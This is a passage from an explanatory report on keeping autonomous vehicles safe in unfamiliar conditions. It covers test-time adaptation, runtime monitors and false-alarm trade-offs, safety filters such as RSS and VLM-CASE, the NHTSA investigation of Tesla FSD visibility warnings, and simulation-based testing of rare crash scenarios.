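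The nuScenes tests used recordings of human drivers, so the planner never controlled the car. This matters more for P²-TTA than for an ordinary planner because P²-TTA learns from where the car went. In the recordings, a competent human chose the car's position, so the planning loss gives the network a little expert guidance. That guidance is absent in a driverless car, where the planner chooses the position. If the planner heads into a flooded lane and the car follows, the planned and actual positions match, so the loss is close to zero.

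Software generated the fog, snow and noise in these tests, and the researchers reset the weights at the end of each scene. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, so the tests don't show what an hour of continuous adaptation would do. In one experiment with a real change of conditions, Fang and colleagues trained a planner called SparseDrive on Boston data and ran it on recordings from three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the other side of the road. Adaptation reduced the collision rate in all three. In One-North it fell from 0.45% to 0.25%, still above the 0.01% in Boston.

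The researchers also ran a small closed-loop test, with five planners each driving ten simulated routes under heavy image noise. Collisions occurred in 33 of the 50 runs without adaptation and 28 with it, compared with 18 on clean images. Every planner's driving score rose, but two had collisions on as many routes as before. Where several configurations were available, the researchers reported the one with the best driving score after adaptation, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The result is encouraging for a first test, but a difference of five runs is not much evidence that adaptation reduces collisions.

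### Adapting the choice of path, or asking an expert

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) applies entropy to choosing a path instead of detecting objects. Its base planner, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 possible paths and picks the best. Centaur samples 100 of them, sorts them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each group. It turns the totals into shares and calculates their entropy, which is high when, say, "slight left" and "forward" have similar shares. It then reduces the entropy with one small update, which uses an average of the calculations from four earlier frames and changes only the part of the network that scores paths.

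The method raised Hydra-MDP's PDMS on ordinary NAVSIM scenes from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. The researchers also picked out 229 difficult frames. On the 39 with bad weather, the score rose from 35.7 to 60.2, though LTF, a simpler planner with no adaptation, scored 62.8. On the 11 that required yielding, for example to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. Two frames could account for that drop, but mistakes in these situations can be fatal.

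Centaur also has the usual weakness of entropy minimisation. In one failed case, Hydra-MDP assigned such high confidence to its original path that the update didn't change which path it chose. Sima and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were open-loop.

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier system that got its corrections from an expert rather than from within the network. It used several models trained on the same expert driving, each of which estimated how likely an expert would be to choose a given plan. The estimates were similar in familiar scenes but varied widely in unfamiliar ones. When the variance passed a threshold, the system asked an expert to drive, recorded what the expert did and updated the models.

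Filos and colleagues trained the models in one simulated town and tested them on features it lacked, such as roundabouts and hills. The system rated each plan by its worst score across the models and chose the plan with the highest rating. Even without updates, this method succeeded at 42% of roundabouts, compared with 20% for a single model. On the most difficult tasks, success improved further as the expert supplied more examples. The simulator's autopilot served as the expert, so the results depend on competent help, as SAGE's did. The researchers also acknowledge that their system needs many examples and is prone to catastrophic forgetting.

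### When each car has its own network

Suppose 1,000 cars leave their depots with the same tested software and all of them adapt as they drive. One spends the morning in fog and another drives into low sun. By midday their software has different weights, and if both meet the same pedestrian at the same junction, one may brake later than the other. The developer has not tested the 1,000 adapted versions now on the road. This is the main objection to test-time adaptation in a safety-critical system. The rules on changing approved software are a separate issue.

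The changing weights would be easy to record. UniAD's 30,208 adjustable weights take up about 120 kilobytes, so saving them twice a second would produce less than a gigabyte per hour. After a crash, an investigator could use the record to reconstruct the network that was driving, but that network would still not have been tested before it drove.

P²-TTA changes only about one weight in 9,500, and on clean images it slightly improved the average path error and collision rate across five planners. But a small update can have a large effect. In UniAD, changing 0.02% of the weights cut the collision rate under noise by about a quarter, so a bad update of the same size might do similar damage.

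Limiting each update doesn't limit the total change either. Fang and colleagues note that P²-TTA keeps the weights close to their moving average, not to their original values. In the earlier example, the clipping limit moves by 0.001 with each accepted update. If the system accepted two updates per second, all in the same direction, a weight that started at 1.0 could move by about 7 in an hour. This is unlikely, but a fixed limit around the original weights would rule it out.

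Resets also stop the drift and return the car to a network that the developer has tested. But each reset discards what the car has gained. On UniAD, adaptation recovered none of the lost path accuracy in the first five frames of a scene, 17% in the next five and about 27% after 25 frames. A reset in the middle of a storm would also suddenly change how the car drives. To use resets safely, a developer would have to test how the car behaves just before and after one.

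P²-TTA's acceptance check catches some bad updates. When the researchers removed it, UniAD's collision rate under noise was slightly higher than with no adaptation (0.96% compared with 0.95%). But the check measures only whether an update would have helped the planner predict the car's last movement more accurately. It doesn't account for pedestrians, traffic lights or the edge of the road. If a car passes a cyclist with 40 centimetres to spare, exactly as planned, the planning loss is zero. On ice, the loss can fall because the planner has learned to predict the slide, even if it doesn't brake any earlier.

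An update can pass a check on past motion and still make collisions more likely. When Fang and colleagues adapted UniAD using the planning loss alone, with all the safeguards in place, they recovered 20% of the lost path accuracy, but the collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. It fell to 0.72% only when they combined the planning loss with perception entropy.

A stronger check would be to run each proposed network on a fixed set of safety scenes before it drives the car. With 1,000 scenes at 50 milliseconds each, this would take 50 seconds, which is too slow for every frame but possible in the background for an occasional update. The developer could also test the adaptation method by running it through thousands of long simulated drives and examining the worst networks it produces. These tests would give an assessor evidence about the range of networks a car might end up with, though weather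 missing from the simulations could still produce networks outside that range.

No production car or robotaxi is publicly known to change its driving network's weights during a drive. The published evidence for doing so comes from recordings and simulators, and the main P²-TTA tests reset the weights after seconds or after a single plan.

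## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and falling back safely

A car whose software can't cope with thick fog can avoid a crash if it detects the problem early enough to slow down, stop or alert a driver. A runtime monitor is a component that checks, during the drive, whether the main system's inputs or outputs are still trustworthy. All the usual kinds of monitor miss some dangerous conditions and raise alarms in harmless ones, so developers have to decide what the car should do when an alarm may be false.

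### How software can detect unfamiliar conditions

The most direct check is on the sensors. Software can count a camera's saturated pixels to detect glare, measure how sharp the image's edges are, and look for patches that don't change while the car moves. At 50 km/h a car covers about 70 metres in five seconds, so a patch that looks the same throughout is probably mud on the lens, though it could be clear sky. For lidar, the software can compare how many pulses return from the road with how many it would expect in clear, dry weather. These checks need little computing power and are easy to test, but they can't detect when the driving network fails to recognise something the sensors capture clearly, such as an overturned lorry.

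To check the network itself, a developer can train several versions of it from different random starting weights and measure how much their outputs differ. If model *k* of *K* gives the output *y_k*, and the average output is *ȳ*, the variance is (1/*K*) Σ(*y_k* − *ȳ*)². Suppose that on a clear day five models output speeds of 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 metres per second for a junction. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.14. In heavy spray they output 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8, the standard deviation rises to 2.6, and the monitor raises an alarm.

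Filos and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to decide when to call an expert, and SAGE includes it in its risk score. But as in shadow mode, models trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake. If none of the five detects a pedestrian in fog, the variance will be close to zero.

Software can also measure how far a scene is from the training data by comparing the network's feature vector *z*, a list of intermediate values, with *m*, the average over the training scenes. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, *D* = √((*z* − *m*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *m*)), where the matrix Σ records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. If two features are unrelated, the formula divides each difference by that feature's usual spread. If one feature has a usual spread of 1.0 and differs from its average by 2.0, and another has a spread of 0.1 and differs by 0.5, *D*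 is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4. The difference of 0.5 contributes more because it is five times that feature's usual spread.

Developers can set the alarm threshold using familiar scenes, for example at the distance that 1% of them exceed. This makes the false alarm rate about 1% in familiar conditions, but the detection rate is unknown until the monitor is tested in unfamiliar ones. The distance also measures only how unusual a scene is, not how dangerous it is. A street decorated for a festival may set off the alarm, while fog that completely hides a pedestrian may produce features close to those of an empty road.

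Prediction errors can reveal problems that a single frame doesn't. If the software predicts a measurement *p* with a typical error *s*, and then measures *q*, the normalised error is (*q* − *p*)/*s*. Suppose it predicts that the car ahead will be 40 metres away, with a typical error of 0.5 metres, and measures 42 metres. The normalised error is 4, which should almost never happen if the prediction model is right. Averaging the squared errors over a second reduces false alarms from single bad readings but delays real alarms. The method can flag a tracked pedestrian who vanishes when nothing is blocking the view of her, but not a pedestrian the software never detected, because it made no prediction about her.

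A different approach is to train a network to predict failure directly. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) trained one network to estimate whether a car will stay safe if its original planner keeps driving. A second network estimates whether a correction could return the car to a state the planner can handle. When the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1, the system corrects the planner's path until the first estimate rises above 0.9.

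The test used 1,708 closed-loop scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. The original planner crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The system intervened in 83% of these 244 and missed about 42. It also intervened in 5.8% of the 1,464 scenarios the planner had handled safely, or about 85. The scenarios involved difficult traffic, not bad weather, where the results could be worse. Delcore's risk predictor, for instance, failed when conditions were more severe than those in its training data.

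### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a car's sensing is seriously degraded in 0.1% of moments. Its monitor detects 99% of those moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of the normal ones. Out of 100,000 moments, 100 are degraded, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

If conditions are degraded a fraction *r* of the time, and a monitor has a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are correct is *dr*/(*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)). In Guan and Li's test, 14% of the scenarios were unsafe, and the original planner failed in about 70% of the scenarios with an intervention. If only one scenario in 1,000 were unsafe, that share would fall to 1.4% with the same detection and false alarm rates.

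Unneeded interventions can do harm. Guan and Li's system repaired 117 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, which they describe as a 48% reduction in safety incidents. But it made 13 safe scenarios unsafe, so the number of unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140, or 43%. At the same rates, the system would cause more failures than it prevented if fewer than about 1.8% of scenarios were unsafe to begin with. It might do less harm in ordinary driving, which is easier than the test scenarios, but a developer would have to check that before using it.

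Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more real problems. If a higher threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 90%, about 47% of the alarms would be correct, and the monitor would miss ten degraded moments out of 100 instead of one. Requiring the alarm to persist for two seconds would filter out brief errors, but a car at 90 km/h travels 50 metres in that time.

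The best threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. If an alarm has a probability *p* of being right, a response is worthwhile when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, where *M* is the harm the response prevents when the alarm is right and *F* is the harm it does when the alarm is false. With *p* at 9%, *M* has to be more than about ten times *F*. Easing off the accelerator probably meets this test, while an emergency stop on a motorway may not. It therefore makes sense to slow down and leave longer gaps after a weak alarm, and to stop only after a strong one. Warnings to a human driver are harder to judge this way because, although each false warning does little harm, a driver who gets ten of them for every real one may start to ignore them all.

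### Handing control to a simpler system

The Simplex design, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that they can check thoroughly. While the complex controller drives, a decision module keeps checking whether the simple one could still bring the car to safety. If the next action would make that impossible, the module switches to the simple controller before the car takes that action. This is useful for learned driving because engineers have to prove only the simple controller and the decision module safe, not the neural network that acts as the complex controller.

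Suppose the backup only brakes in a straight line. On the dry road in the earlier stopping-distance example, a car at 90 km/h needs about 58 metres to stop. The module has to switch while the nearest obstacle is at least that distance away plus the distance the car covers between checks. If the road is wet and the true friction coefficient is 0.4, the car needs about 92 metres. Switching at 58 metres would end in a collision at about 59 km/h, even though the backup and the switch worked as designed.

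Braking isn't always the safest response either. In one of Guan and Li's scenarios, a car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle entered from the side. Under the original planner, the car braked harder but still hit the other vehicle. The estimate of future safety had fallen below the threshold about five seconds earlier. The corrected system avoided the collision with three short interventions that shifted the path left and raised the car's speed from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second. When the researchers cancelled either of the first two interventions, the vehicles collided.

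The safety guarantee that Guan and Li claim for their method covers only states from which the car can return to the planner's own safe region. It also assumes that each action has a single predictable result and that the system can identify the recoverable states exactly. In the tests, neural networks estimated those states, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the tested software.

### Safety filters and what they assume

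A safety filter leaves the learned planner in control but blocks or changes any plan that breaks a formal rule. One well-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, build on its rule for the smallest safe gap to the vehicle ahead:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*āρ*² + (*v* + *āρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v_L*²/(2*b_L*)

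Here *v* is the car's speed, *ρ* its response time and *b* its braking deceleration. The formula allows for acceleration of up to *ā* during the response time. The last term is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while braking from speed *v_L* at up to *b_L*.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *ā* = 1 m/s² and *b_L* = 8 m/s². On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the following car needs a gap of about 8 metres. On snow with a coefficient of 0.2, the gap rises to 48 metres if the vehicle ahead can still brake at 8 m/s², but is about 11 metres if the snow limits both vehicles' braking equally. RSS guarantees that a car following its rules won't cause a collision only if the response time and both braking figures are right or cautious.

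Online reachability checks calculate everywhere each road user could reach. For example, a pedestrian who can run at up to 3 metres per second could be anywhere within 3 metres after one second and within 6 metres after two. The software accepts a plan only if the car stays clear of these areas and can finish with a safe stop. If the software can't verify a new plan in time, the car carries out the stop from the last verified plan.

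This guarantee depends on other people staying within the assumed limits on speed, acceleration and behaviour, and on accurate measurements of where everyone is. If the software assumed that any oncoming driver might swerve across the centre line, the car could hardly use an ordinary two-way road. Developers therefore usually assume that other drivers follow some traffic rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover drivers who break them.

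A filter that relies on the perception system's list of objects can't protect the car from an object missing from that list. If fog hides a stopped car, RSS has no gap to enforce and the reachability check has no area to avoid, so both accept a plan that drives into it. A developer can reduce the risk by treating any road beyond the sensors' reliable range as possibly blocked, which limits the car's speed. But this doesn't help when the network wrongly marks nearby road as clear. A separate check for any lidar or radar reflection in the car's path would catch some of these cases, though it might also make the car brake for spray.

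### Safety limits set by a language model

In the RSS example, the required gap ranged from 8 to 48 metres, so a filter with a fixed friction setting will be dangerous on snow or needlessly cautious on dry roads. VLM-CASE, published in July 2026, uses a vision-language model to change the limits during the drive.

Every two seconds, the model takes an image from the front camera and labels the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather (clear, heavy rain or dense fog), the time of day and the artificial lighting. The system converts the surface label into a friction coefficient *μ* and the other labels into a visibility score *o* between 0 and 1. A conventional controller, which updates 20 times per second, must stay within limits calculated from these two numbers.

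The friction coefficient *μ* sets *b* in the RSS formula, up to the limit of the brakes. It also limits braking and steering together, because both use the same grip: √(*a_x*² + *a_y*²) ≤ *μg*, where *a_x* is the acceleration along the road and *a_y* the acceleration across it. On snow, with *μ* = 0.2, the tyres can provide at most 1.96 m/s² in total. A bend that requires 1.5 m/s² across the road leaves about 1.3 m/s² for braking, so the controller slows the car before the bend.

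Poor visibility adds (*d*₀ + *τv*)(1 − *o*)^*α* to the required gap, where *d*₀ and *τ* set the size of the extra margin and *α* is at most 1. When *α* is below 1, the formula is more cautious than Yang and colleagues describe. They write that a moderate loss of visibility adds only a small margin, but with *α* = 0.5, for example, a visibility score *o* of 0.83 already adds 41% of the full margin.

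The researchers tested the system in the CARLA simulator, including scenarios in which the vehicle ahead braked hard to a stop. They compared it with an ordinary controller, with the same safety limits fixed for a dry, clear road, and with VLM-MPC, an earlier system in which a language model adjusts the controller but not the safety limits. Each figure shows the share of 18 runs that succeeded:

| Conditions | Ordinary controller | Fixed limits | VLM-MPC | VLM-CASE |
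|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear day | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wet road, heavy rain at night | 50% | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| Snow, clear night | 6% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With fixed limits, the car slid out of its lane on snow because the controller assumed dry-road grip. When there was no vehicle ahead, the car completed six of 18 runs on snow both with and without the fixed limits, while VLM-CASE completed all 18 at an average of 44 km/h.

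These results support adjusting the limits, but the tests were favourable to VLM-CASE. Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned the language model on 8,448 images from the same simulator, which raised its accuracy at identifying the road surface in test images from 84.5% to 99.4%. They also matched the friction values to the simulator, so a correct label always gave the correct grip, whereas grip on real snow varies much more.

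The model also has no label for ice and cannot output "unknown". If it labelled black ice as a wet road, the system would use a friction coefficient of 0.4 when the true value might be 0.1, and the car would need four times the braking distance its limits allowed for. Even a correct label can arrive late, because the two-second interval and 1.2 seconds of processing mean that a car at 90 km/h could travel about 80 metres between a new surface coming into view and its limits changing.

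VLM-CASE also depends on detecting the vehicle ahead. If it has no valid reading of that vehicle, it uses a large default gap, which switches off car following. It would therefore leave no extra margin behind a car hidden by fog, even if the language model had correctly identified the fog.

### Stopping or asking for help

When a driverless car can't continue safely, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. It might pull into a parking space or onto the hard shoulder, or stop in its lane if it has no better option. Stopping in the lane is the easiest manoeuvre for a car with poor sensing, but it can be dangerous. A following car that needs 92 metres to stop on a wet road, as in the Simplex example, would hit the stationary car if fog cut visibility to 60 metres. Robotaxis have also blocked junctions and stopped in floodwater.

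The car has to reach the stopping place with whatever sensing still works. If slush suddenly covers the cameras and lidar, the car can no longer look for somewhere to stop, so it needs to have a safe stop planned at all times, based on its most recent record of clear road. If that record extends 40 metres ahead, the car must already be driving slowly enough to stop within that distance, and it has to assume that nobody steps into the space in the meantime.

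Remote staff can help once the car has slowed or stopped. The car might send images of some cones, and a person can tell it whether the lane is closed or suggest another route. If the staff only advise, the car still does the steering and braking, so a short delay in the connection isn't dangerous. But this help is too slow when a pedestrian is two seconds away, and the car must first detect that it needs help.

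Remote assistance needs a working connection and a free member of staff, but bad weather affects many cars at once. If a cloudburst produces 300 requests that take two minutes each, and 20 people are on duty, the last car will wait nearly half an hour.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

In driver assistance, the human driver is the fallback, so any warning has to come early enough for the driver to act. A driver who needs three seconds to look up and understand a warning will travel 75 metres at 90 km/h before braking. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's FSD gives drivers enough warning in poor visibility.

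Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

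By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, says that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

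Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That doesn't mean it would have prevented those three, and it apparently wouldn't have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

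Tesla has also said publicly that a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Outsiders can't easily check this. Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold a presentation on the technique, arguing that publication would help competitors (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that another of Tesla's answers has no public version. Tesla later requested confidentiality for data on 22 incidents, in another *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), and on eight more, in a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026).

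On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and extended it to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raises concerns about the detection system both as Tesla first deployed it and after the update. It lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 requests. It defines the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The defect concerns conditions that the car can't clear, so ordinary rain that the wipers can handle may not count. NHTSA asks for the alarm thresholds of two versions of Tesla's visibility monitor, and for each version's numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks how many training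 examples included fog, glare or dust, how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

Several requests concern the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants the evidence behind that decision. It also asks about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether any made the system miss more real hazards. Other requests cover an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" and the accuracy of public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

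Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including the crash data, the "Radar Saves Us" material and the changes to reduce false braking. The alarm counts and the reasons for the 2024 alert change were still due in August. NHTSA wrote the memo before either deadline, so it doesn't show whether Tesla met them. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, describes the investigation as active.

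NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation to decide whether a possible problem deserves closer study, and an engineering analysis to study it in more depth. It can then seek a recall or close the case, so an investigation is not a finding of defect. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes an engineering analysis as often the last step before a recall. However, on the day it sent the 24 requests, NHTSA closed a separate preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because of "low demonstrated hazard", according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

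Nine crashes also don't give a crash rate. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. To judge the warnings, the regulator would also need to know how often FSD encountered glare, fog or dust without crashing, and in how many of those cases it warned the driver in time.

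## Testing rare situations in simulation and on closed courses

Road testing finds rare failures slowly. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts the average US driver's crash rate at about 1.9 per million miles, or one crash every 530,000 miles. Suppose one mile in 1,000 is in freezing rain, where crashes are ten times as common as average. A test fleet that drove as well as people do would then have one crash in freezing rain about every 53 million miles.

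Developers therefore create rare situations themselves. They alter recorded drives, write scenarios, search for scenarios that make the software fail, or use a trained model to generate whole scenes. These methods can expose a fault in days, but the result is useful only if the artificial situation is enough like the real one.

### Altered recordings and written scenarios

To replay a drive, software places the other road users in their recorded positions while the planner drives a simulated car through the scene. An engineer can then make a pedestrian step out half a second earlier, or lower the road's grip. But the recorded road users can't react. If the new planner brakes for a puddle that the original driver ignored, the vehicle behind keeps moving as recorded and runs into the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have braked.

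Software can instead generate new movements for the other vehicles. Hu and colleagues used this method to create the dangerous traffic in their tests of SAGE.

A scripted scenario starts from a description instead of a recording. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a kind of driving-licence test with 14 scenarios, covering the crash types that make up 71.5% of urban crashes. The cut-in scenario has two variables, the gap to the vehicle that cuts in and the difference in speed. If a vehicle cuts in 5 metres ahead, travelling 5 metres per second slower, the car has to brake at 5²/(2 × 5), or 2.5 m/s², to avoid hitting it, ignoring reaction time. With a 2-metre gap, it has to brake at 6.25 m/s².

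The researchers graded each case by comparing the braking it requires with how hard human drivers brake in real cut-ins. These grades would not apply on snow. At a friction coefficient of 0.2, the car can't decelerate at even 2 m/s², so it could not avoid the easier of these two collisions by braking.

Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, passed six of the 14 scenarios in simulation. A collision in any run meant failure. Autoware avoided pedestrians on a marked crossing in all 50 cases, but failed 26 of the 33 cases in which someone crossed elsewhere. In one of those failures, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, and the car braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s². A Tesla using FSD passed ten cases from two scenarios at about 20 mph on a test track, but ten cases are too few to estimate a failure rate.

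Scripted tests miss failures that nobody thought of. Liu and colleagues found one by running Autoware in continuous simulated traffic. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to the car Autoware was driving, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to automated vehicles in 2018, automates the search for such faults. The search software controls disturbances, such as a pedestrian's steps or errors in a sensor reading, and learns by trial and error which sequences make the car crash. It gains points for a crash and loses points for each unlikely disturbance, so it tends to find the most probable way for the car to crash. A crash that requires five independent disturbances, each with a probability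 of 1%, has a probability of one in 10 billion, so it would score lower than a crash that requires a single disturbance with a probability of one in 1,000.

Without the penalty, a search can produce crashes of little practical interest. Feng and colleagues trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest the car and rewarded it only for crashes. In one result, three vehicles boxed the car in, with one cutting in, another changing lanes and the last accelerating. An engineer learns from this that the planner can fail, but not how often it would.

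Newer methods are designed to keep the simulated traffic believable. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an opponent to cause only crashes that count as valid failures under its rules for plausible driving, though the opponent is a single vehicle on a simulated two-lane highway. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) penalises simulated traffic for departing from normal behaviour. According to the paper, earlier searches cope poorly with many moving road users and often rely on a few hand-picked variables. If road grip isn't one of those variables, the search won't find a crash that happens only on ice.

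### Estimating a crash rate from exaggerated traffic

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in simulation, then adjusts the results to reflect how often those events really happen. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one trip in 100,000, and the software hits her in 10% of these cases. The true rate is one collision per million trips, so a simulator that reproduced ordinary traffic would need about 100 million trips to produce 100 collisions.

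The developer now makes the pedestrian step out 1,000 times as often, on one trip in 100. In 100,000 simulated trips, she steps out about 1,000 times and the car hits her about 100 times. Each collision counts as 1/1,000 of a collision, so the total is 0.1 in 100,000 trips, or one per million. This is the same estimate as before, from the same number of simulated collisions but one-thousandth as many trips.

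In general, the weight of a crash is *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the probability of the sequence of events *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulator. To estimate the crash rate, the developer adds up the weights of all the crashes and divides by the number of simulated trips. A crash on a trip where the pedestrian never stepped out has a weight of about 1, because the developer hardly changed the probability of such trips.

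The method needs a realistic *P*. If pedestrians really step out on one trip in 20,000, the estimate is five times too low, and running more simulations won't correct it. The method also works only if *q* is above zero for every sequence that could cause a crash in real traffic. If the simulator contains no black ice, crashes on black ice add nothing to the estimate.

### The speed-up from dense reinforcement learning

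In busy traffic, choosing which events to make more frequent is hard. A poor choice produces crashes with very different weights, so a few of them dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the events. Their simulated vehicles normally behave like drivers in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network makes one of them more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. They reward the network for reducing the variance of the estimated crash rate, not for the number of crashes it causes.

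The method is called dense reinforcement learning because the software removes moments with almost no risk of a crash in the next second from the training data and joins up the rest. Most moments on a road are like this, and the network learns nothing about crashes from them. In the crash search described earlier, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, which it had failed to do with all the data.

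The researchers compared how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
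| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The figure of 2,100 is well supported, because Feng and colleagues also ran about 234 million ordinary tests on that simulated highway and got a matching crash rate. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but the saving was smaller than that because the crashes had unequal weights.

The claim that the method can be 100,000 times faster is based on tests in which a real Lincoln running Autoware drove on a closed track among virtual vehicles. Nobody could have run 25 million ordinary track tests for comparison, so that figure must have been calculated, apparently from the crash rate that the fast method had itself estimated. A speed-up of around 1,000 to 2,000 is therefore safer to quote. The university's publicity was inconsistent, since Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the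 time and cost of AV testing* (2023) claims both a factor of 1,000 and a 99.99% reduction in test miles, which would be a factor of 10,000.

None of these tests varied the weather. Feng and colleagues modelled moving vehicles and road layouts, and suggest that others could add weather by collecting large amounts of real driving data. Collecting that data for freezing rain would require the slow road driving that the method is supposed to replace.

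Liu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later checked their simulated traffic against Michigan crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times. The researchers also tested Autoware in accelerated traffic and estimated that it would crash about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They assumed daytime and sunny or cloudy weather. The crash rates matched closely for human drivers, so this doesn't show that the simulator reproduces the mistakes of driving software.

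The Michigan group has since used simulated near misses for training as well as testing. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports a 90% improvement in a vehicle's safety performance from training on near misses and crashes together, but doesn't give the crash rates before and after. Near misses help partly because they are about 1,000 times as common as crashes in simulated testing. Henry Liu, who led the work, also describes a "seesaw problem", in which another fault appears after training fixes the first. A developer should keep some scenarios out of training, or the software may pass its tests only because it was trained on the same scenarios.

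### Worlds generated by a learned model

A learned model can generate a snowy street without anyone building it by hand. Waymo announced one such model, its World Model, on 6 February 2026, as Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos to generate interactive 3D scenes. Waymo (2026) trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

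Engineers can control the simulated car's movements, change the road layout and the other road users, or change the weather by describing it in words. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, snow on a palm-lined tropical street, a tornado, a fire, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Others show a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way and an elephant in the road. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data for Waymo's car.

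If the simulated car takes a very different route from the recorded one, a scene reconstructed from the recording breaks up where the cameras recorded nothing. Waymo's World Model avoids this by generating the missing parts. Waymo says the generated scene stays realistic, but those parts are the model's guess at what was there.

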